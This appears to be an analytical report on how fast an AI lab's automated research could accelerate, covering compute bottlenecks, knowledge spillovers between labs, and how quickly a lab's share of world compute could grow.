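If AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, a takeoff has a top speed that depends on how much compute the lab has for testing ideas. A lab with 11% of the world's AI compute would have a lower top speed than a pooled model predicts, but it could still speed up by the same multiple of its starting pace. The growth equation used so far implies no top speed, because it assumes that enough extra labor can offset any shortage of compute.

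### How extra labor reaches a ceiling

Economists drop that assumption by using a constant-elasticity production function:

**R = [α · E^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

R is still research input, E experiment compute, L labor and α the weight on experiments. The new parameter, ρ, sets how well labor can replace compute. At ρ = 0 the function becomes the earlier E^α · L^(1−α). If ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab could keep speeding up by adding labor alone. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can raise research input. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is 1 when ρ is 0 and approaches 0 as the inputs approach perfect complements.

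When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so R can never exceed α^(1/ρ) · E. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) · E, or 32 times E. A lab that starts with one unit of each input could raise its research input at most 32-fold by adding researchers.

| ρ | R with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
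| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses the 32-fold example and treats R as the pace of software progress itself. If researchers also duplicate each other's work, the pace rises only with R^λ, and a λ of 0.5 reduces the 32-fold ceiling to 5.7-fold. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of about two-thirds on experiments, the ceiling on R would fall from 32 to 7.6.

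A ceiling also ends acceleration. Once R stops rising, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if ρ is negative, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed staff of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

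The acceleration weakens long before R reaches the ceiling. With equal weights and ρ at 0, 1% more labor always raises R by 0.5%, so progress accelerates if λ/β is above 2. If ρ is instead −0.2, 1% more labor raises R by only 0.2% once labor has grown a thousandfold, and progress then accelerates only if λ/β is above 5. The central estimates of λ/β from publications are 1.2 to 1.9.

### One firm's ceiling

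The ceiling on R is proportional to experiment compute, so a firm with a share s of the world's compute has s times the pooled developer's ceiling. Its starting R is also s times as large, so both can speed up 32-fold. Doubling both inputs still doubles R, so the firm's pace remains s^λ times the pooled pace, even at the ceiling.

The multiple is the same only if the firm's staff is proportional to its chips. Suppose two labs employ the same number of researchers, but one has half as much experiment compute. The lab with less compute already has more labor per experiment, so it starts closer to its ceiling and can raise R only 23-fold, while the other can raise it 32-fold.

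A bottleneck also makes the number of AI researchers less important. In the earlier example, replacing 2,000 human researchers with 2 million AI researchers made the lab 5.6 times as fast, but with ρ at −0.2 it would make the lab only 3.2 times as fast. A modeller who assumed the lab had all the AI researchers that the world's chips could run would then overstate its pace by a factor of 1.2, instead of 1.7. If the modeller also assumed the lab had the world's experiment compute, the error would rise to a factor of three, whatever the value of ρ.

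### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They infer it from how labs respond to price changes. A lab trying to minimize its research costs will buy more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and it will shift its spending more if one input can easily replace the other.

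Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, these trends give an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. Compute and labor would then be strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would put no ceiling on research.

Their second model counts experiments at the scale of the lab's newest models:

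**frontier experiments = x · research compute ÷ training compute**

Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If tests a thousandth of the full size are enough, x is 1,000. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The labs kept increasing compute per employee anyway, which suggests that staff could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra labor alone adds nothing.

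Whitfill and Wu put the standard error at 0.42 after allowing for their doubts about the data. Even if σ were two standard errors above their estimate, at about 0.74, the ceiling on R would be only about sevenfold with equal weights.

| Sample or method | σ, compute model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
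| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay levels used to isolate wage changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results of these checks qualitatively similar. But changing the compute prices lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, which would mean the inputs are weak complements. With equal weights, the ceiling would be over 300, which is too high to matter early in a takeoff.

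The data have a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the error would matter little. But they acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time, because their assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

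The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. It contains no separate information about how many experiments the labs ran. Headcount is a rough measure because it includes product and operations staff.

Whitfill and Wu see one reason to prefer the second model. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This evidence is weak because errors in the training compute estimates could cause such a drop on their own.

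Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose that labs randomly vary how much labor and compute each research team gets, perhaps using AI agents as the labor to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for "both" would also help measure λ.

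OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This might be evidence that labor and experiments are not strong complements, because if they were, cheaper labor should have taken a smaller share of the research budget. But the agents started from a very small share and did some work that people would otherwise have done, so the share of the budget going to all labor, human and AI, may not have risen.

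### Why the bottleneck might be loose

Davidson wrote his essay before Whitfill and Wu made their estimates, and the estimates of ρ he had came from other industries. These ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a top speed of roughly 2 to 100 times the starting pace. One estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, implies about 6 times.

He gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than the industrial estimates imply. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a takeoff could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times.

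Estimates of ρ over longer periods are also closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize production around whatever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize a lab's work in days or weeks. But they would first have to discover which new methods work, which could require slow experiments.

Davidson's own range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, depends largely on his judgment of how fast progress could get with unlimited labor. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Unlimited labor could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimize every part of the software. He grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The same judgment would imply a different ρ if researchers duplicate work. With λ at 0.5, a 30-fold increase in pace needs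 a 900-fold increase in R, which requires a ρ of about −0.1.

Within this range, Forethought expects compute to make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too optimistic at the lower end. A thousandfold increase in labor raises R 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10-fold if ρ is −0.2.

Davidson also argues that a lab needs only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck, such as better scaffolding or a way to learn from small tests. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. The METR note finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

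At the other extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Labor then has no effect, so the assumption rules out a software-only takeoff, as they say explicitly. They defend the assumption as plausible and convenient but present no direct evidence for it.

Poor ideas may also limit the research of current AI agents, even when experiments are small and cheap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on agents and chips. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results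 come from a single run.

### When experiments must be near frontier size

Davidson's most direct argument against the bottleneck is that chips matter to research only because they run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both labor and experiments, and R would grow in proportion to A whatever the value of ρ. Progress would accelerate if λ were greater than β, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would not need to be reduced for scarce compute.

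A sceptic can answer that useful experiments must be close in size to the lab's largest training runs. If each test had to use 1% of the lab's compute, the lab couldn't run more than 100 at once, even though better algorithms would make the model in each test more capable.

Davidson thinks this objection implies that AI progress should have slowed over the past decade, which it did not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has been falling throughout that time. But the bottleneck depends on how many experiments one lab can run, and Davidson counts the whole world's. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth of 4 to 5 times for training compute and 3.3 times for the world's chips. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, so the number of frontier experiments it could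 run may have fallen only slightly.

How a lab's share affects that number depends on what determines the size of its largest run. Let W be the world's compute, e the fraction of a lab's compute that goes to experiments, and T the compute for its largest run. Over a given period the lab can afford

**N = x · e · s · W ÷ T**

If the largest run takes a fixed fraction t of the lab's own compute, then T = t · s · W and N = x · e ÷ t, which doesn't depend on s. The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on experiments and other research in 2024 could have paid for roughly 11 full-sized tests at about $400 million each. A lab with a tenth as much compute, divided in the same way, could also have run roughly 11 tests, each a tenth of the size.

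If a lab must match the size of its better-supplied rivals' runs, T is fixed and N falls in proportion to s. N falls faster if the lab must also pay for the final run. A lab with a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion research budget would have $850 million left after one $400 million run, enough for only two full-sized tests.

The two cases imply very different takeoff speeds. Suppose frontier experiments are such a tight bottleneck that extra labor adds almost nothing. If the size of the runs depends on the lab's own compute, a lab with 11% of the world's compute would improve its software almost as fast as a pooled developer. The pooled developer would still have better models, because it could train them with nine times as much compute. If T is fixed instead, the lab's pace is multiplied by s^λ, which would make it three times slower with λ at 0.5.

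The first case fits the largest lab better, since no rival has more compute for a single run. A smaller lab might have to match the leader's runs to keep its customers or to test ideas whose benefits appear only at a certain size. During an internal takeoff, though, a lab could put off building larger models and use its efficiency gains to run more experiments.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

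Small tests can mislead because some algorithms help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their experiments on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other published innovations added a further factor of less than ten.

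They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Transformers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and developers adopted a new rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. Together, these changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure is an extrapolation, since the largest transformer in their scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters.

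A small test would still have shown that the transformer was better than the LSTM, because it needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance. It needed 29 times less to reach a higher one. But small tests did mislead researchers about how much training data to use. An influential 2020 study recommended too little data for large models, partly because it used small ones. Its rule worked about as well as the later rule within the range it had tested. Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same benefit at every size, so small experiments should measure them well.

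More recent work suggests that careful tuning makes small experiments more useful. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the performance of models with up to 268 million. The results depended on how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they saw no predictable relationship between size and performance. With 64, they could estimate the relationship roughly, and their estimate was accurate only with 256.

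That much tuning would suit a lab with plenty of AI researchers. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU. At that rate, the 780,000 H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for research other than final training runs could complete more than 70,000 searches of 256 combinations every day. But even the largest model in the study was tiny by commercial standards, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate. Their method also covers only changes to the model, and changes to the data may need different techniques.

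Developers have successfully made longer extrapolations. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites an accurate prediction of a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. If such predictions were always reliable, x would be 1,000, and OpenAI could run 11,000 smaller tests instead of 11 full-sized ones. But researchers have to run some larger experiments to confirm that a result carries over.

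A large x would make research faster, but it wouldn't affect whether progress accelerates if it stayed constant. A rising x could raise the maximum research input. For example, if AI researchers learned to get the same information from tests a tenth as large, the maximum would increase tenfold.

Scale could also limit how far a takeoff goes. In an extreme case described by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise capabilities, measured in effective training compute, only up to a limit proportional to the square of actual training compute. A lab with 11% of the pooled compute would then stall at about 1% of the level the whole pool could reach. However, past algorithms may have favored large scale simply because labs expected to have more chips each year. A lab with fixed compute would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as academic labs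 already do to some extent.

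## What a lab loses when research stops flowing between labs

OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Every leading lab has improved its software partly with ideas that came from researchers and chips outside the lab, so its share of world compute understates the research behind its past progress. If those ideas stopped arriving during a takeoff, the loss could cancel out a fivefold increase in the lab's own research effort, but it would hardly matter after a fiftyfold increase.

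The growth equation used so far omits outside research. The one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also omits it, where each lab's software improves only through that lab's own compute and labor.

### Outflow and inflow

When a lab stops publishing, its rivals learn less from it, but it can still read their papers, download their models and hire their staff. It learns less from them if they stop publishing too, or if they fall so far behind that they have little to teach.

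If a leader keeps its research secret, rivals may eventually do the same, and those that relied on the leader's results will improve more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats algorithmic progress as shared by all developers, but acknowledges that progress at smaller developers could slow substantially if leading companies keep their innovations to themselves.

Suppose a lab does 10% of the world's AI research, and half the value of everyone else's work reaches it. If effort simply adds up, the lab's research input is

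**0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55**

Automation then multiplies the lab's own effort by five. If the inflow continues, the lab's total input rises to 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95, a 1.7-fold gain. Without the inflow, its input is only 0.50, slightly less than before the lab automated anything.

The lab needs a 5.5-fold increase in its own effort to make up for losing the inflow. In general, this break-even multiplier is one divided by the fraction of the lab's original input that it produced itself. Beyond that point the inflow would still help the lab, but less and less as its own effort grows. The last column below assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research input (λ = 0.5).

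| Own effort multiplied by | Input with inflow | Input without inflow | Loss of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 17% |
| 45 | 4.95 | 4.50 | 5% |
| 100 | 10.45 | 10.00 | 2% |

By a multiplier of about 45, the loss is small compared with the uncertainty about λ.

Outside research affects the speed-up even when it keeps arriving. In an earlier example, replacing 2,000 human researchers with 2 million AI researchers multiplied a lab's research input by 32 and its pace by 5.6. That calculation credited the lab with all of its past progress. If 0.45 of the original 0.55 in progress came from outside, the pace rises only 2.6-fold with the inflow and 2.4-fold without it. Most of the shortfall arises because automation inside one lab doesn't speed up research elsewhere. If every lab automated to the same degree and kept sharing, the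 speed-up would again be 5.6-fold.

Adding outside research to a lab's own is a crude way to combine them. Outsiders duplicate some of what the lab does, so the sum overstates the value of their work to the lab. But they also try things the lab would never have tried, and one such idea may be worth more than a lot of extra effort on the lab's own plans.

### How much of past progress was shared

The most important known advances in training efficiency were public. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain to Google's transformer and DeepMind's rule for balancing model size against training data. OpenAI got those gains from outside research, while Google had largely produced them itself.

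This method can find only published innovations. They account for a 3,360-fold gain out of the estimated 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of more than six unexplained. Secret improvements could explain part of that gap, though the original estimate may be too high.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for secret improvements directly. They collected scores for 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer. They attributed the remaining variation in scores to the individual models. Progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

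They then compared the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On their test-score scale, extra compute contributed 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. Leaving aside compute and the model-specific remainder, which was negative, shared progress accounted for about 70% of the improvement. For the smallest models that could reach a modest score, shared and company-specific progress contributed about equally.

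The 7.5-fold figure depends heavily on which models are included. Including only the major developers' models gives shared progress of about twofold, which is statistically indistinguishable from none, while including only their larger models gives about fiftyfold. The method also assumes that each company's advantage stayed constant, so a secret that a lab discovered halfway through would be counted as a feature of particular models, not as part of the company's advantage. The data leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the compute figures for many closed models are outsiders' estimates. Developers can also improve together without learning from each other if several find the same trick independently.

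Taken at face value, outside shares of roughly 50%, 70% and 88% give break-even multipliers of 2, 3.3 and 8.3. The invented example, with an outside share of 82%, is toward the high end of that range.

Rivals can often reproduce an advance that its inventor never explained. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that information about AI improvements seems to leak out quickly, and that researchers have replicated breakthroughs with little information about how they worked. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described its training method.

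Four months is fast by the standards of other industries. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals typically learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. Spillovers in other industries are also large. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated that research and development returned about 21% to the firm that paid for it and 55% to society as a whole. But the gap between those figures is the combined benefit to everyone else, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the world's AI research reaches one lab.

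### Papers

Leading labs have become less willing to publish methods that would help a competitor. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and now requires several approvals before publication, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

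OpenAI still publishes often, but mostly on subjects other than how to train a better model. In early November 2026, the six newest entries on its publication list, OpenAI's *Research*, were all on other subjects: laboratory biology, Linux security, engineering design, everyday tasks, the detection of misbehaving models, and mathematics. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that developers reveal least about their most advanced models and share few details of how they train them, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

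Private AI companies valued at over $1 billion took a leading role in only 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, according to a preprint from John Ioannidis's group at Stanford, reported in Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The count understates how much research a lab can still get from others, because it excludes listed companies such as Google and Meta, and because many startups now announce results in blog posts and technical reports instead, as Grasso (2026) points out in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*. A few papers can also have a large effect, since OpenAI alone received 39% of these companies' citations.

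Nearly all AI papers come from people outside these companies, and most of those authors would presumably keep publishing if the leading labs stopped. If leading rivals supplied half of the inflow in the worked example and universities and smaller developers supplied the rest, the automated lab would have an input of 0.725 after the rivals stopped publishing, which is still 1.3 times its original input. Academic researchers rarely have enough chips to test an idea at full scale, but a lab with many AI researchers could read their papers and run the larger tests itself.

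### Open models, staff and shared tools

Open-weight models have partly made up for the loss of published papers. Grasso reports that Chinese companies consistently publish more than American ones. One Chinese company, Moonshot AI, put the weights of its Kimi K3 model online in 2026. American developers use such models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a claim by the South China Morning Post that the American startup Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data.

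Anyone with a model's weights can study its architecture and behavior, but not its training data or the experiments that failed. Knowing which experiments failed could save a rival a lot of compute.

Staff take that kind of knowledge with them when they leave, and labs can do little to stop it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites legal scholarship saying that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. Fortune (2026) described high-profile departures from DeepMind and its struggle to keep top researchers. These moves help the lab that hires the researchers, and a leader with money and plenty of compute should find it easy to attract them.

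Researchers who change jobs would probably carry less knowledge between labs during a takeoff, even if no lab tried to prevent it. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will understand the results well enough to pass them on.

Shared software is less of a concern. Many developers build and train neural networks with PyTorch, a free library that began at Meta. If the sharing stopped, a lab would keep the version it already had, and automated engineers could write many of the later improvements.

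### Learning from rivals' products

A company can also learn from a rival's product, most directly through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

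By October, new defenses had reduced the amount of harvested data by around 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI has tried in particular to protect its models' hidden reasoning, which can contain information missing from the final answer. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attackers recovered that reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra.

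Both companies measured their own defenses, and attackers have other options. Some buy logs of legitimate users' conversations, a practice Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls, but IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical evidence confirms this.

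Distillation mainly transfers knowledge from the leader to its rivals. The leader therefore loses nothing directly from better defenses, although its rivals may have less to teach it later. A lab that kept its best model internal would completely prevent rivals from distilling it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, while a fifth expected public release. Some mentioned that a company might sell a weaker version and keep the full model for itself.

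Safety concerns could lead to the same result. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Both companies have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish about their models, partly to protect trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

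### If the leader is already ahead

A leader may lose little without its rivals' research if its own unpublished work is already better. Publication delays make this more likely. At the recent pace, with software efficiency tripling each year, a paper held back for six months is behind by a factor of about 1.7 when it appears. A lab moving five times as fast would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in those six months, which is about a 16-fold gain.

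*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) gives a more general reason why a secretive leader could stay ahead. In its model, whoever can see the best existing solution can improve it in small steps, while everyone else must start from something worse or attempt a larger leap. A lab that keeps its best AI model secret would have this advantage over its rivals. But disclosure can also make the frontier advance faster in the paper's model, so secrecy might protect a lab's lead while slowing its progress.

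More sharing might not produce more research overall, because labs could respond by doing less of it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that weigh the benefits of advanced AI against its dangers. If every lab published all its findings immediately, each would take account of the full danger its research added. With three labs, research input would then be less than a fifth of what it would be if the race ended but findings stayed private. The result is a theoretical benchmark, and no group of labs is close to publishing this way.

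A lab can be ahead overall and still be wrong about something important. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a scaling rule that led developers to train large models on too little data, and DeepMind researchers published the correction two years later. Without that correction, OpenAI might have found the mistake itself, but it would have wasted compute on every large training run until it did.

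The case for secrecy is therefore weak in the first months of automation, when several labs are close together and the leader's research effort has grown only a few-fold. It becomes much stronger if that effort grows 50-fold or more while outside research continues at its old pace.

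## How fast the leader could enlarge its share

A lab that learns little from its rivals' research could still try to acquire their chips. At recent rates, the leading lab's share of world compute would rise by at most about a third in a year, from 11% to 15%, which is too slow to matter much in a six-month takeoff. The share could also jump suddenly, as when Anthropic gained the use of an entire SpaceX data center within weeks in May 2026, but that happened only because SpaceX had spare chips.

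### Growth of the firm and growth of the share

A firm's share grows only if its compute grows faster than the world's:

**growth of the share = growth of the firm's compute ÷ growth of the world's compute**

OpenAI's compute has recently grown fourfold a year while the world's has grown threefold, which implies that OpenAI's share rises by a third each year. Most of OpenAI's growth only kept its share from falling.

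With a parallelization exponent (λ) of 0.5, fourfold growth in a firm's compute doubles its research pace. With a constant share of world compute, the firm's compute would have grown threefold and its research pace 1.7-fold, so the rising share adds only 15%. A modeller who already includes growth in world compute should add no more than that for the rising share.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their joint share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

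They couldn't keep this up for much longer, because they would run out of new chips to buy. If a firm with share s multiplies its compute by f in a year, and the world's stock multiplies by w, the firm needs this fraction of the chips added that year:

**s × (f − 1) ÷ (w − 1)**

With f at 4 and w at 3, the fraction is one and a half times the firm's share.

| Years from the start | Joint share of world compute | Fraction of the next year's new chips needed |
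|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 53% |
| 3 | 47% | 71% |
| 4 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 126% |

In the sixth year, the two labs would need to add more chips than the world did. They could make up the difference by taking existing chips from other users, but once they had nearly all the world's chips, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

They could keep quadrupling after that only if chip production sped up. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. In 2026 that spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output, and was taking most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

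Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and warns that there is too little data to establish stable trends. The illustration also leaves out the other large labs. If Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX also gain share, the room to grow will run out sooner.

### Plans for 2026 and 2027

The leaders' plans imply slower gains than the illustration does. OpenAI has forecast internally that its data centers will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown from 1.9 GW at a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's compute per watt improved by about a third each year between 2023 and 2025. If that rate continued, its compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

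If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, OpenAI's share would then rise from 11% at the end of 2025 to about 14% two years later. If the world's stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, the most recent rate Epoch AI has reported for 8-bit compute, the share would reach about 18%. At the illustration's growth rate, it would reach nearly 20%. The AI 2027 scenario projects a similar range, 15% to 20%, for its leading company.

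Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW of power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. In May some forecasters expected it to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, so it may be behind those forecasts. If its chips improved as OpenAI's did, going from 1.4 GW to 3.5 GW would multiply its compute by about 3.3, but doubling its power in 2027 would multiply it by only 2.7. Anthropic's share could therefore stop growing in 2027, while others still held most of the world's compute.

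OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. That figure dates from the spring and may turn out too low. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA in December, reports that OpenAI's spending surged in the second half of the year. Some of the extra money goes to higher prices rather than more chips. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

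### How long each route takes

A lab can add compute in several ways. The times below are measured from the decision to add compute until the chips are working. The times for outbidding other tenants and buying a firm are rough guesses, and the others come from recent examples.

| Route | Time | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Renting spare capacity | Hours to weeks | Usually a few thousand GPUs at most |
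| Outbidding other tenants | Weeks to months, as contracts end | Depends on the price |
| Taking over a rival's cluster | One to two months | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
| Reserving new data centers | Several months for the first chips, years for the rest | Up to several gigawatts |
| Building a data center | Three to four months at the fastest, usually one to two years | Hundreds of megawatts or more |
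| Buying another firm | Probably many months | Depends on the firm |

In 2025 Epoch AI found that cloud customers could often rent hundreds or low thousands of GPUs at short notice for weeks or months, and that Google Cloud took reservations as little as six hours ahead. But 2,000 H100s would add only about 0.1% to the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Larger blocks are scarce, and The Indian Express reports that Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of demand.

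A lab that can't find spare chips can try to outbid other tenants for theirs. To double its share from 11% to 22%, the leader would need one in eight of everyone else's chips. Long-term contracts cover many of those chips, so it would have to wait for contracts to end or pay the tenants to leave.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data center in Memphis, is the best example of a fast transfer between rivals. Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that it would get more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. SpaceX described a slightly longer ramp-up in its stock filing, quoted in Willison (2026), with lower fees in May and June while the capacity came online.

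Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100e, about 23% of the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If Anthropic divided the new chips between research and customers as it did the old ones, and λ is 0.5, the added compute would have made its research about 11% faster.

The transfer was quick because the chips were already running, SpaceX could do without them, and Anthropic paid well. SpaceX had moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2 and told investors that it wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive reported. The first agreements cost Anthropic $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic's payments for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 therefore come to $15 billion a year, more than the $12.9 billion at which Epoch AI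 puts the cost of building Colossus 1.

Anthropic has since rented much more from SpaceX. By autumn the agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to have the full capacity in December 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that it will then pay about $3.1 billion a month. Measured by price, the rental will have grown roughly 2.5-fold in about seven months. A cooperative rival can evidently supply a lot of compute in the time a short takeoff might last.

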